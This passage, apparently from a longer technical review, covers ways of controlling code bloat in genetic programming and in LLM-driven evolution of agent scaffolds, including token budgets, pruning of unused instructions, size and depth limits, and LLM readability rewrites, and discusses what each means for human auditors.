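Size penalties need some changes before they can work on agent scaffolds. The same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so an exact tie in scores means little. The builders of a scaffold may also care more about what it costs to run than about how long its code is. In RRSI, Xia and colleagues allow for this noise when comparing scores and limit growth in the tokens the model uses, but leave every part of the scaffold open to editing.

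The search may combine only a few separate edits in each candidate, and that number falls over the run:

*budget = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T))*

Here t is the current round and T is the total number of rounds, and the search rounds the result to a whole number. In a 20-round run that starts with a budget of three edits, the budget is two at round 10 and one by the end. With one edit per candidate, it is much clearer which change affected the score. This should also help a reviewer, but the budget doesn't limit the size of an edit, which could add one line or a thousand.

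An LLM critic then reads the changes and rejects any that refer to particular tasks or answers, or that add inert code. In the coding run it screened 38 candidates and rejected one outright, because the edit changed a different component from the one declared. That rejection is useful for auditing, since the written record would have been misleading, but the critic rejected no candidate in that run for adding inert code.

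Next comes the closest equivalent to a size penalty. If a candidate's gain is larger than the noise, its extra cost has to satisfy

*ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ × ΔS*

where ΔC is the relative increase in tokens and ΔS is the gain in score. The coding run tests each candidate on 178 attempts. The allowance there is 10%, plus 25% for each additional attempt that succeeds. A candidate that succeeds seven more times may use up to 185% more tokens, so the search accepted one that used 130% more. A candidate with four more successes would have an allowance of 110% and would fail with the same cost.

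This works like a linear penalty on token use above an allowance, but it only determines which candidates are eligible. The search still picks the eligible candidate with the highest score, even if another scores almost as well and uses far fewer tokens. The allowance is also relative to the current scaffold, so increases can compound. Four accepted edits that each raise token use by 25% would together multiply it by 2.4.

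When a candidate's score gain is within the noise, the coding search ignores the gain and accepts the candidate only if it saves tokens or uses a kind of component that no accepted edit has used before. The search rejected one early candidate that raised the score by 1.69 points but used 26.1% more tokens. It also rejects candidates that save tokens if their score falls too far, such as a later one that used 13.6% fewer tokens but lost 2.81 points.

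Finally, the search lists a component for removal if no edit to it has improved the score within the last four or five rounds, depending on the task. By the paper's formula, this includes a component that helped early on and hasn't been edited since. The removal still has to pass the same tests as any other candidate, so a component should survive if losing it clearly lowers the score, but the tests don't protect one that matters only in situations outside the test tasks.

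### What the token budget achieved

Xia and colleagues tested the constraints by evolving a scaffold on 120 legal tasks from a benchmark called Harvey LAB. They then ran it unchanged on 40 other legal tasks and on three benchmarks of professional and office work that the search had not used. They used Claude Opus 4.8 as the fixed model throughout.

| Version | Tasks used for evolution | Other legal tasks | Average on unseen benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
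| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original scaffold | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Evolution without constraints | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Without the constraints on proposals | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| Without the constraints on acceptance | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

Unconstrained evolution gained 3.4 points on the tasks used for selection but only 0.6 on the unseen benchmarks. RRSI gained 1.1 points on the selection tasks and 3.9 on the unseen benchmarks. Much of what the unconstrained search added was therefore useful only on the selection tasks, and would count as bloat if fitness were measured on new tasks.

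Xia and colleagues report a 30% saving in tokens compared with unconstrained evolution, though the figures in this table give 36%. The RRSI scaffold still used 55% more tokens than the original, so the constraints slowed growth but didn't stop it.

The constraints on acceptance account for most of the saving, since removing them raised the cost by almost half. The ablation doesn't separate the cap on cost from the other acceptance rules, such as the critic and the allowance for noise, so it is unclear how much of the better transfer came from penalising cost and how much from rejecting edits tailored to the legal tasks. In classical GP, too, controlling size doesn't always prevent programs from overfitting their tests.

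The gains also appeared in other fields. A scaffold evolved on command-line tasks improved from 74.2% to 80.2% on those tasks and from 82.0% to 83.8% on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs. A scaffold evolved on engineering designs raised the score on an unseen engineering benchmark from 17.7 to 22.0. Simulators graded those designs, so the improvement can't have come from writing in a style that an LLM judge would score highly.

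Xia and colleagues then repeated every evolution run, and the average on the three unseen office benchmarks was 43.7, almost the same as before. They also evolved a scaffold with Gemini 3.5 Flash and gave it to the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, whose success rate on command-line tasks rose from 11.2% to 14.6%. At least some of the additions therefore helped a model other than the one they had evolved with.

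### Fewer tokens don't mean less to read

RRSI doesn't measure the length of the scaffold's source or how well people understand it. The token count and the amount an auditor has to read can easily move in opposite directions. An instruction in the prompt uses tokens every time the model reads it, but a thousand lines of code that never call the model use none. A search under this budget can therefore save tokens by moving rules from the prompt into code, which may take longer to read than the instructions it replaced.

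The budget also gives little reason to remove dead code. Suppose an edit only deletes 200 unused lines from the coding scaffold. The score stays the same, no tokens are saved, and the edit uses no new kind of component. It therefore earns zero under the rule for gains within the noise, which requires more than zero. In practice, small random differences in the token count would decide whether the edit was accepted.

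Still, the scaffold that RRSI produced on the legal tasks looks easier to review than its competitors. In 20 rounds, the search evaluated 32 candidates and accepted four edits. One makes the agent check the coverage and depth of its work before finishing. The other three are short checks of the finished file, such as a check for numbers that appear in the source documents but in none of the agent's files. All four run at the same point in the program, so a reader knows where to look.

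TTHE, another method that Xia and colleagues ran from the same starting scaffold, added ten blocks of instructions totalling about 8,500 words. About 1,000 of these apply only when the agent has to mark up changes to an existing document. They have no effect on benchmarks without such tasks, but the model still reads them on every attempt, and a human auditor would have to read them too. The TTHE scaffold scored 38.0 on the unseen benchmarks, 1.7 points below the starting scaffold.

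The comparison describes one final scaffold per method, and Xia and colleagues chose what to highlight. Nobody asked people to find faults in either scaffold. But longer instructions use more tokens and give an auditor more to read, so a token budget often helps the auditor too, at least for prompts.

### Deleting instructions that never came into use

RRSI treats a lack of recent gains as a reason to consider deleting a part. Giampieri (2026) argues in *Cortex* that a part should stay if the tests never used it. The Cortex tool adds and removes written instructions for Claude Code, a coding agent. Some are rules, which load automatically when the agent opens a matching file. Others are skills, which the agent sees as short descriptions and can choose to open in full.

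To decide whether to delete an instruction, Cortex runs each relevant task three times with it and three times without. It keeps the instruction if removing it loses at least two successful runs overall, if any task loses more than one of its three runs, or if a task that always passed now fails even once. Otherwise, Cortex deletes the instruction, provided the instruction fired at least once in the runs that included it. A rule fires when it loads, and a skill fires when the agent opens it.

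The last condition protects instructions for rare situations. Removing a skill that a developer needs twice a year would look harmless because it wouldn't change the results of an ordinary set of tests. The same is true of the security policy in OpenHands. Giampieri also cites a study of robots and other physical agents in which deleting clauses that the test tasks didn't need left safety conditions, such as consent, untested.

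The same condition means that some useless instructions can never go. Giampieri planted four skills in a finished set of instructions to see what Cortex would do:

| Planted skill | Expected result | Actual result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useless advice | delete | deleted |
| Other useless advice | delete | kept, because two tasks lost runs without it |
| A skill that no task could reach | skip | skipped |
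| A skill that the agent never opens | test and report as unmeasured | left out of the test |

The agent never opened the useless skill that Cortex kept, so the lost runs were probably due to chance. This is likely to happen with only three runs per task. Suppose the agent passes each of six tasks 95% of the time, with or without a certain skill. There is a 54% chance that at least one task passes all three runs with the skill and then fails a run without it, which is enough for Cortex to keep the skill under its rule. Cortex did keep all four instructions that were needed, and removing any one of them lost at least nine runs.

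Skills that the agent never opens may be common. When Cortex tested new skills whose descriptions the agent saw at every step, the agent had 198 opportunities to open one and never did. If a developer added such a skill by hand, the deletion test could never remove it.

Cortex relies more on keeping useless text out in the first place. A new instruction has to be triggered, win at least two more runs than it loses, and not clearly worsen results on any task. None of 20 deliberately useless skills got in, but the agent didn't open any of them during the tests, so this doesn't show that Cortex would reject useless text that the agent reads.

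In a small test project with four unusual coding conventions, the accepted instructions raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on new tasks involving those conventions from 21.5% to 76.5%. Cortex also counts the characters that the agent has to read at every step. The new instructions added nothing to this count because each one was tied to particular files. When Giampieri removed those ties from one run's instructions, the count rose from 559 to 1,688 characters. An auditor has to read the full text of the instructions whether or not they are tied to files.

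Which instructions are unnecessary also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 88.9% of the convention tasks without any added instructions, and with it Cortex found that two of the four instructions in one run could be removed. One was clearly redundant, since the stronger model passed every new task of that kind without it. Deleting the other may have been a mistake, because it still appeared to help on new tasks, though the improvement could have been due to chance.

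When an instruction never fires, Giampieri proposes adding a task that needs it, so that the deletion test can measure whether the instruction helps. But someone first has to work out what situation the instruction was for, which takes the same careful reading as an audit.

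## Do size limits stop the growth?

A size limit stops programs from growing past it but does little to slow growth below it, and can even speed up that growth for a few generations. The limit excludes any program that exceeds it, however well the program scores, while a size penalty makes long programs less likely to reproduce.

### A depth of 17

The best-known limit in GP is Koza's default, which caps trees produced by crossover at 17 levels. Crane and McPhee, in *The Effects of Size and Depth Limits on Tree Based Genetic Programming*, quote Koza as writing that this is "not a significant or relevant constraint on program size", because a tree of two-input functions could still contain 131,072 functions and leaves.

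Crane and McPhee tested how much of that space GP would use. They chose a toy problem that strongly encourages bloat. Each operator in a tree is labeled 0 or 1, each leaf is labeled 0, and a tree is perfect if its root is 1 and everything else is 0. A perfect tree can therefore be almost any size. They counted depth slightly differently from Koza, so their limit of 17 allowed up to 262,143 nodes. The populations settled at an average of about 42 nodes, and the largest of nearly 100 million programs had 341 nodes.

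The trees stayed small because they were thin, with a few long branches reaching the depth limit while most of the tree stopped well short of it. The earlier formula for the depth of a random tree, 2√(πn) for n operators, gives a depth of 17 at about 23 operators, or 47 nodes, which is close to the average size Crane and McPhee found. They got a similar average when they instead limited size to 118 nodes.

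A depth limit does not guarantee thin trees, though. In one run with a limit of 23, the trees became bushy early on by chance. The average program grew to about 50,000 nodes, compared with about 70 in the other runs at that limit, and some programs had more than 3.7 million. The run took eight hours instead of five minutes. This happened once in more than 300 runs, but anyone who needs a firm maximum size is better off limiting the number of nodes or lines than the depth.

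### What happens to a child that is too big

The search also needs a rule for children that exceed the size limit, and that rule affects which programs spread. Suppose two equally fit parents, one short and one long, each produce 100 children. All of the short parent's children fit the limit, but 60 of the long parent's are too big.

| Treatment of an oversize child | What the long parent leaves | Side effect |
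| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a parent in its place | 40 new children and 60 unchanged copies | programs near the limit multiply |
| Give it a fitness of zero | 40 usable children | 60 places go to programs that can't reproduce |
| Try again with the same parents | 100 new children after about 250 attempts | the extra crossovers produce more tiny programs |
| Try again with new parents | fewer children than the short parent | the same, and long parents lose ground |

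Koza used the first rule, which the textbook chapter *GP Theory and its Applications* calls a serious problem because the search most often copies the parents that are most likely to break the limit. The chapter adds that depth limits fill the population with bushy trees whose branches nearly all reach the limit, while size limits produce stringy trees that nearly all approach the maximum size.

Populations don't always grow to the size limit. Brameier's linear programs nearly reached their limit of 200 instructions. But Crane and McPhee gave oversize children a fitness of zero, and their programs averaged only about a third of the 118-node limit. Most were small and a few were much larger. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that the treatment of oversize children caused the difference in growth, but it is the effect one would expect from the table.

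The limit also has to leave room for a solution. *GP Theory and its Applications* suggests estimating the smallest possible solution and adding 50% to 200%. The 6-multiplexer needs at most 25 nodes, so the limit would be between 38 and 75. Langdon's evolved program had 111 nodes of effective code at generation 400, so it wouldn't have fitted even with all its inert code removed. Under such a limit, the search would have found a more compact solution or none. Nobody knows the smallest workable size for an agent scaffold, so any such limit is a guess.

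### Faster growth at the start

In *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits*, Dignum and Poli found that a size limit can initially make programs grow faster. They first gave every program the same fitness, so that only crossover and the limit affected length. With limits of 25, 50 and 100 nodes, very short programs became more common than with no limit. One likely reason is that crossover usually produces a long child and a short one, and a limit excludes only the long one.

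Once fitness matters, these additional short programs should strengthen the crossover bias described earlier. Dignum and Poli tested this on a four-input parity task, using limits from 75 to 150 nodes and averaging over 100 runs. For the first 10 or 15 generations, before programs reached the limit, the most common program length was higher under tighter limits.

Dignum and Poli looked at the most common program length, which GP papers rarely report, and suggest that this is why nobody had noticed the effect before. Limits are still worth using because they hold later in the run. Dignum and Poli recommend starting without a limit and applying one only when the average length passes a threshold. The problem should matter much less with LLM-driven mutation, where crossover bias is weak.

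### Limits that rise with the best program

A fixed limit does nothing until programs reach it. Silva and Almeida (2003), in *Dynamic Maximum Tree Depth*, proposed starting with a low limit and raising it only when a deeper program is the best found so far. They kept Koza's 17 as a fixed ceiling. Here is how the rule would treat seven children in a run where the limit starts at 6 and the best error so far is 10:

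| Child's depth | Child's error | Decision | Limit afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 12 | accept, because it is within the limit | 6 |
| 8 | 11 | reject, because it is too deep and not the best | 6 |
| 8 | 9 | accept, because it is the new best | 8 |
| 7 | 14 | accept, because it is within the new limit | 8 |
| 12 | 9 | reject, because it only equals the best | 8 |
| 18 | 3 | reject, because it is above the ceiling | 8 |
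| 4 | 2 | accept, because it is the new best | 8 |

A parent replaces each rejected child. The fourth child is worse than the second and almost as deep, but it is accepted because the third raised the limit for all programs. After the last child, the best program has only four levels, but the limit stays at 8. A later variant, called "heavy", would return the limit to its starting value of 6.

Silva and Almeida compared the dynamic limit with Koza's limit alone and with lexicographic parsimony pressure, which prefers the smaller of two equally fit programs. On a curve-fitting task, the dynamic limit produced significantly smaller trees than either. On a three-input parity task, it also did so when the limit started at 6, and adding lexicographic parsimony pressure made the trees smaller still. The programs could still reach good fitness, but the population became less varied.

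The curve-fitting result is useful because Silva and Almeida detected almost no inert code in the trees. They checked whether a branch could replace the whole tree around it, so they missed expressions such as −(−x) that could be shortened. The limit therefore kept trees small in a case where a simple clean-up at the end would have removed little.

Silva and Ernesto Costa later tested several versions on curve fitting, the artificial ant, five-bit parity and the 11-bit multiplexer. The original version, with a depth limit that only rises, matched the best fitness reached under Koza's limit on all four problems, with significantly smaller trees, though runs under Koza's limit found perfect solutions more often on two of them. Dynamic limits on the number of nodes usually led to worse fitness, which Silva and Costa couldn't explain. These limits also didn't set a firm maximum, because two parents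 within the limit could have a child of any size.

Smaller trees could still be mostly inviable code. On the artificial ant problem, at least about 60% of the code was inviable for most of the run under every size limit tested.

A program can also raise a dynamic limit with an improvement of any size. In the example, a program of depth 17 with an error of 8.99 would have raised the limit from 8 to 17 for the whole population, while reducing the error by only 0.01. Scores for agent scaffolds are also noisy, so one lucky run of a large scaffold could raise the limit permanently. Repeating the evaluation before raising the limit would help, but would take more compute.

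Silva and Almeida point out that the method can produce a series of solutions, each more complex and more accurate than the last, so a user can choose one simple enough to understand. An auditor could also read the series in order and see what the search gained each time it allowed more code.

### A quota for each length

Operator equalisation controls how many programs of each length the population contains. In the first version, from Dignum and Poli, in *Operator Equalisation and Bloat Free GP*, the user chooses the target numbers. The search creates a child, looks up the probability of accepting a program of that length, and either accepts the child or tries again. After each generation it adjusts the probabilities:

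*new probability = old probability + 0.1 × (target − actual number) / target*

Dignum and Poli used 10,000 programs of up to 100 nodes and divided the lengths into 50 groups, so the target for an equal distribution is 200 programs per group. If a group's probability is 0.8, the formula lowers it to 0.775 when the group contains 250 programs and raises it to 0.85 when the group contains 100. On a curve-fitting task, the lengths came close to an equal distribution within about 20 generations.

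The method therefore gives close control over length, but the user has to know which lengths to target. On a ten-input parity task, targets that favoured long programs led to better solutions than a plain limit of 100 nodes, and a target that favoured short ones did worst. On the curve-fitting task, none of the targets beat the plain limit by the end, although the smallest exact solution has only 19 nodes. Short programs did well there at first, but the search later needed longer ones.

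This version takes little compute because it can reject a child program based on its length alone, without running it. Dignum and Poli reported no unusually long runs.

A later version, described in *Reassembling Operator Equalisation* (Silva, 2011), sets the quotas automatically and needs no maximum length. It gives each length a share of the population in proportion to the average fitness of programs of that length. If three lengths have average fitnesses of 2, 4 and 3, a population of 90 would have quotas of 20, 40 and 30. When a quota is full, the search still accepts a child that is the best of its length. It accepts a child longer than any allowed so far only if that child is the best of the run, as with a dynamic limit.

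To apply these exceptions, the search has to run many programs that it then throws away. Silva acknowledges that the method is inefficient, but argues that finding short, accurate programs may be worth a longer search. A longer search would be harder to justify with LLM-driven mutation. If the search rejected half of the children, it would need two model calls and two evaluations for each program it kept, and evaluating an agent can take hours.

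Silva tested the method on predicting how much of a swallowed drug reaches the bloodstream, with 500 programs over 50 generations. Average program length levelled off with this method but kept rising in standard GP. Accuracy on molecules not used in the search didn't differ significantly between the methods.

Surprisingly, this success came from nearly equal quotas. The quotas should have favoured the lengths with the fittest programs, but a few programs had such enormous errors that differences between the others had little effect on the quotas. Suppose the average errors at four lengths are 30, 35, 40 and 1,000,000, and fitness is the distance below the worst. The first three lengths have fitnesses of 999,970, 999,965 and 999,960, so they get almost the same quota.

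Silva then made all the quotas equal on purpose. Average length levelled off at about the same value as before, and the error on the data used for the search was significantly lower than with any other method. The error may have been lower simply because the search rejected more children and so tried more programs. The explanation for the short programs is more convincing. Equal quotas keep part of the population at short lengths even after longer programs score better, so the search keeps looking for good short ones.

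### Limits when a language model writes the code

LLM-driven systems can limit where the search writes, how much it writes, or both. They commonly limit where it writes by marking the start and end of the editable region with comments in the source file. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, a similar framework from Sakana AI, both do this. Everything outside the region, such as the code that loads the data and calls the evolved function, is meant to stay as a person wrote it. An auditor who has checked that code once needn't read it again, as long as the framework actually blocks edits to it.

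Markers don't limit how long the region between them can get. The versions of OpenEvolve released in 2025 had a separate limit that, by default, rejected any program longer than 10,000 characters, or about 250 lines at 40 characters per line. ShinkaEvolve had no equivalent default limit when it came out in September 2025.

The model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, might stop the growth. The parent program has to fit in the window along with the instructions, scores and any other programs the search includes. At ten tokens per line, a window of a million tokens could hold about 100,000 lines of code, far more than anyone could audit. The limit on the length of a model's answer is often much lower, but it restricts only complete rewrites. An LLM that returns short edits can keep extending a program that is too long to write out in one answer.

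OpenEvolve's defaults also included both a suggested limit and an enforced one. Once a program passed 500 characters, the prompt suggested simplifying it, but the search accepted programs of up to 10,000 characters. An auditor could rely only on the enforced limit. In SlopCodeBench, instructions to avoid wasteful code generally didn't slow the decline in quality.

Stating a length limit in the prompt, as *LLM-Meta-SR* does, is still useful when the framework enforces a limit. If the prompt omits the limit, the LLM may keep generating programs that the framework rejects, and each one uses a model call.

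OpenEvolve's archive also worked somewhat like equal quotas. By default, it sorted programs into a grid by length and by how much they differed from other programs. A new program competed only with the one already in its cell, so a short program could survive even when longer ones scored better. But the search still returned the program with the highest score, whatever its length. To benefit from the short programs, a person would have to look through the archive and decide whether one was good enough.

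### What an auditor gains

With an enforced size limit, an auditor knows the most code they will have to read before the search starts. If a careful review covers 200 lines an hour, a program of at most 250 lines takes at most about 75 minutes, however many generations produced it. A size penalty doesn't guarantee a maximum, because a large enough gain in fitness can outweigh the penalty.

Those 250 lines can still be hard to read. The 66-line replacement for Prism's placement rule relies on an unexplained assumption, yet it would easily have passed OpenEvolve's limit.

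A size limit can also make code harder to read as a program approaches it. Suppose a program has 9,900 characters and the LLM is adding a feature that needs 300 more, which would exceed the limit. The LLM could make room by removing a redundant function, but it could also delete comments or shorten "failures_before_stop" to "f". Under a character limit, all of these savings count equally. A line limit gives the LLM no reason to shorten names, but it encourages packing several steps into one line. Counting syntax-tree nodes avoids both problems. Programs below the limit aren't under this pressure, so a generous limit harms readability less than a penalty on every character.

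The more serious risk is that logic moves to places the limit doesn't cover. For example, an evolved program could be twelve lines that load a file called rules.json and apply the rules in it. If the search can also edit that file, it can add thousands of rules without making the program any longer. Logic can also move into prompts, since a scaffold can replace a hundred lines of code with a page of instructions to the model.

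A size limit on one part of a scaffold could miss much of its growth. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the search could edit seven kinds of file, so a limit on the shell tool's code alone would have left it free to extend the system prompt, the middleware and the memory. The rules on deleting files were already split between code and instructions, so the search could easily have moved more of them into the prompt.

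A size limit meant to help an auditor should cover the combined length of everything the search can write, including prompts, data files and stored memory. The framework should block writes anywhere else. Libraries need a different rule, because one import can bring in 50,000 lines that the search didn't write. Counting those lines would rule out most useful programs. With a fixed list of permitted libraries, the auditor would know in advance which outside code the program can call.

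## Can a language model keep evolving code short and readable?

A language model can write short, readable code during an evolutionary search, but it doesn't do so reliably when selection depends only on score. In the most direct test so far, programs stayed fairly short when the prompt stated a length limit and length also counted in selection.

A language model may help keep evolving code readable because it learned from code people wrote for other people to read. It often chooses good names and explains steps unprompted, which random edits can't do. It can also simplify code when asked. For example, the three-line program from the opening section computes an unused z and adds x − x to its answer. Random mutation would need at least two lucky deletions to clean it up, but an LLM can reduce it to x * x + x + 1 in a single edit.

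An LLM can also merge matching steps from two programs into one. In one crossover in *LLM-Meta-SR*, one parent evaluated formulas on groups of at least 7 data points and the other on groups of at least 10. The child used groups of at least 8, so it had one sampling step instead of the two it would have had if the parents had been joined end to end.

Models can also supply meaningful names. Peitek and colleagues made every name and comment meaningless in a copy of their 230 Java files. After five rounds of refactoring for readability, these files had about as many lines of code and methods as the files that had started with good names. The new names fitted the code in the samples the researchers checked. Such renaming could help with evolved programs whose variables have names like r2.

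### Readable programs from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The best-known examples of readable evolved code come from two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch and its successor, AlphaEvolve. FunSearch evolves a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). FunSearch's programs are easy to read partly because the system evolves so little code.

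Both systems can evolve a program that directly builds a mathematical object, such as a graph. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues suggest in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) that this may steer the search towards simple solutions, because many elegant objects can be described in short code, while many messy ones may need longer code.

Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for Borg, the system that organises work in Google's data centres. The rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google DeepMind also values the code for being human-readable, predictable, and easy to interpret, debug and deploy. An auditor would want these qualities, but this is the developer's own description, not the result of a test with readers.

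Georgiev and colleagues had mixed experiences applying AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. They mostly used a "search mode", in which each evolved program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. The final object often comes from a chain of specialised programs, each starting where the last one stopped. Georgiev and colleagues say these programs are not easy to interpret. They used this mode when they wanted a good object and didn't care whether people could understand the method.

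In "generalizer mode", AlphaEvolve had to write one program that worked for many problem sizes. This was harder, but people could sometimes build on the results. One of the resulting constructions inspired a paper by the mathematician Terence Tao, a co-author of the study. In another case, an AI system called Deep Think worked out from the program why the construction was correct, and a third system turned that argument into a computer-checked proof.

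An unreadable program does little harm in mathematics, because people can check the object it found without reading the program. They can't do this with a scaffold or a scheduling rule, because they will use the program itself.

These examples are selected successes. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve matched the best known constructions on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat them on about 20%. No similar figure exists for how many of its programs people could follow. Some of the success may also be due to the people who set up the problems. Setup took Georgiev and colleagues up to a few hours per problem on average, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

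AlphaEvolve can also use a separate LLM to grade a program's simplicity. The search then adds the grade to the program's other scores or discards programs that fail. Novikov and colleagues cite simplicity as an example of a quality that is hard to capture in an ordinary scoring function. Their illustration of a typical edit lengthens the code. The prompt asks for a new idea to improve an image classifier, and the LLM replaces three lines that define parts of the network with six.

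### The same search with and without bloat control

*LLM-Meta-SR* tested bloat control by removing it. The system evolves selection operators, functions that choose which formulas become parents in a GP search. An LLM writes each new operator, and the system keeps 20 operators and runs for 20 generations. It scores each operator by using it in a GP search on each of four datasets and measuring how well the resulting formulas predict data the search hasn't used. A perfect score is 1.

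Bloat control has two parts. The prompt tells the LLM to stay within 30 lines, and selection considers length as well as score. The selection rule is a form of two-objective selection in which an operator loses points for each program that beats it on score and length, and loses more if the two are similar. Here is an invented example with room for three survivors:

| Operator | Score | Lines | Beaten by | Similarity to that operator | Points | Result |
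| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.86 | 120 | none | – | 0 | survives |
| B | 0.85 | 45 | none | – | 0 | survives |
| C | 0.84 | 90 | B | 0.7 | −0.7 | drops out |
| D | 0.80 | 60 | B | 0.2 | −0.2 | survives |

C scores higher than D but drops out because it is too similar to a longer version of B. A stays, at 120 lines, because no shorter program matches its score. A would also be the final result, since the system returns the highest-scoring operator regardless of length. The rule therefore seems to work mainly by changing which programs the LLM is given as parents, since an LLM given mostly short programs is more likely to write short ones.

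The next table gives the median length and score of the best operators. Some prompts also included advice on what makes a good selection operator.

| Model | Advice in the prompt | With bloat control | Without bloat control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Mini | yes | 50 lines, score 0.85 | 124 lines, score 0.85 |
| GPT-5 Mini | no | 36 lines, score 0.81 | 211 lines, score 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | yes | 43 lines, score 0.84 | 80 lines, score 0.84 |
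| GPT-4.1 Mini | no | 41 lines, score 0.75 | 222 lines, score 0.75 |

All these versions leave out the system's method of pairing parents with complementary strengths, so bloat control is the main difference within each row. The complete system did slightly better, with a score of 0.86 for both models and a median of 47 or 48 lines.

Without bloat control, programs were about two to six times as long and scored no better. This fits the definition of bloat well, though it doesn't show that the extra lines did nothing. The longer programs may have used different methods that worked equally well. The pattern also held when mutation produced five of every 20 new operators instead of one. The best operator then had 48 lines with bloat control and 101 without, and both scored 0.82.

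These lengths are uncertain because each median comes from only three runs. For GPT-5 Mini without bloat control, the median of 124 lines had a spread of 64 lines, and the median of 211 lines had a spread of 122. The 222-line figure comes from one run because the other two didn't finish within 24 hours.

The ablation also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. It apparently removed the 30-line limit from the prompt along with the length rule in selection. It also changed how programs survived. With bloat control, parents and children competed for the same 20 places, but without it, each new generation replaced all of the old one except its best program.

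Every version with bloat control had a median above the stated limit of 30 lines, even though the count left out blank lines and comments. *LLM-Meta-SR* added the selection rule because LLMs don't always keep to a length they are given.

The advice in the prompt partly tests whether asking a model for concise code works, because one of its six points was to prefer clear, concise logic. In the runs without bloat control, GPT-5 Mini's programs were 124 lines long with the advice and 211 without it, and GPT-4.1 Mini's were 80 and 222. But the programs written with the advice were still about twice as long as those with bloat control. The advice also came with a template of the operator's main steps, which may have shortened the code more than the request for concise logic did.

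### Letting the score decide how complex code should be

van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2026), in *LLaMEA-SAGE*, gave the LLM explicit instructions about the structure of its code. Their system measures each program's features, such as its cyclomatic complexity, the depth of its syntax tree and the number of parameters its functions take. It then trains a statistical model to predict a program's score from these features. Before each mutation, it picks the feature with the most influence on the predicted score and tells the LLM to increase or decrease it.

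This could have made programs simpler, but the advice was almost always to increase something, most often total cyclomatic complexity or the total number of parameters. Van Stein and colleagues warn that this trend is specific to their benchmark and that the correlations may not be causal. As in their earlier work, longer programs may score better only because they come later in a run.

The LLM mostly changed the feature in the advised direction when it was prompted to refine a program, but it did not follow the advice when it was prompted to write a new and different algorithm.

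In the runs that van Stein and colleagues plotted, the prompt to refine a program usually made it more complex, while the prompt to write a new algorithm almost always produced a simpler one. Growth therefore seems to come largely from building on existing code. A search could undo some of this growth by occasionally starting afresh, but it might also lose improvements that took many steps to find.

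Another system in the comparison repeatedly deletes part of a program and has an LLM rebuild it. It used the fewest tokens, which van Stein and colleagues attribute to its simpler code, but its programs performed clearly worse on the main benchmark. The worse performance may have had causes other than this editing method, because the systems also differed in other ways.

The guided search found good programs sooner than the same search without guidance. On the main benchmark, its average best score after 50 evaluations was higher than the unguided search reached in 200. But each search had only five runs, and the difference in overall progress was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The results show that an LLM can follow instructions about complexity, and that instructions derived from the score may well be to increase it.

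### Repeated requests to improve readability

A search could also include a separate step that asks the LLM to make the code more readable. When Peitek and colleagues asked for this, their files grew by about a quarter before levelling off, and the number of methods per file rose from about three to six. Each shorter method may be easier to read, but the reader has to follow more calls between methods.

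The levelling off is encouraging because it suggests an LLM doesn't keep adding code forever when it has no score to improve. It fits Gurkan and colleagues' finding that an LLM mutating programs without selection tends to return to the same few structures. In an evolutionary search, though, other edits would keep adding code between the clean-ups.

The wording of the request changed the results considerably:

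| What the prompt emphasised | Effect on files that already followed good practice |
| --- | --- |
| readability in general | more lines and methods, and almost no comments left beside the code |
| readability, especially names | little change in length or number of methods, but constant renaming |
| readability, especially comments | more comments than under the general request, mostly settled after the first round |

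Under the prompt about names, the LLM was still renaming things in about a fifth of the lines in the later rounds. It sometimes switched back and forth between similar names because it had no record of earlier requests. An auditor comparing two versions would have to look through many changed lines that do the same thing as before. One remedy is to tidy the code only once, at the end of the search. Another is to keep a fixed list of names that later edits must not change.

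### Tidier code that behaves differently

A clean-up should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, but an LLM can't guarantee that. Peitek and colleagues had usable tests for 154 of their files. They ran 59,489 tests across all versions, and 1,070 failed, mostly because the code no longer compiled or its behaviour had changed. A few failures came from the test setup and also affected the original files. The pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round.

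The failures mostly involved edge cases such as empty input, which an evolutionary search may never test. Selection would remove rewrites that fail its tests, so only faults that the tests miss would survive. If each rewrite had a 0.5% chance of introducing such a fault, the chance of at least one would be 3% after six rewrites and 39% after 100.

A pure clean-up is easier to check than other edits, because the old program provides the right answer for any input. A script can run both versions on thousands of random inputs and compare the outputs. This works well for a function like Borg's scheduling rule, but less well for a scaffold, because an agent may act differently on each run even when its code is unchanged.

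Omni, the best operator that *LLM-Meta-SR* evolved, is short and passed its tests, but it has a fault. It judges formulas on 50 small groups of data points. It takes 25 of these groups from consecutive stretches of the data, with at least seven points in each, so it cannot fill them all with fewer than 175 points. The fault did not appear during the search because even the smallest dataset, with 240 points, gave the operator 192 to use.

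On a dataset of 100 points, only 80 would be available, filling 12 of the 25 groups and leaving 13 empty. For each empty group, Omni picks the least complex formula, however inaccurate. So 13 of the 50 formulas it chooses this way would be picked only for their simplicity.

The researchers found this fault by reading the code closely. They fixed it by replacing the empty groups with extra randomly drawn ones, and the repaired version did better on datasets of up to 100 points. This is some of the best evidence that keeping evolved code short helps an auditor. The missing case would have been harder to notice in a program of 211 lines, although nobody tested that.

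### Comments that aren't true

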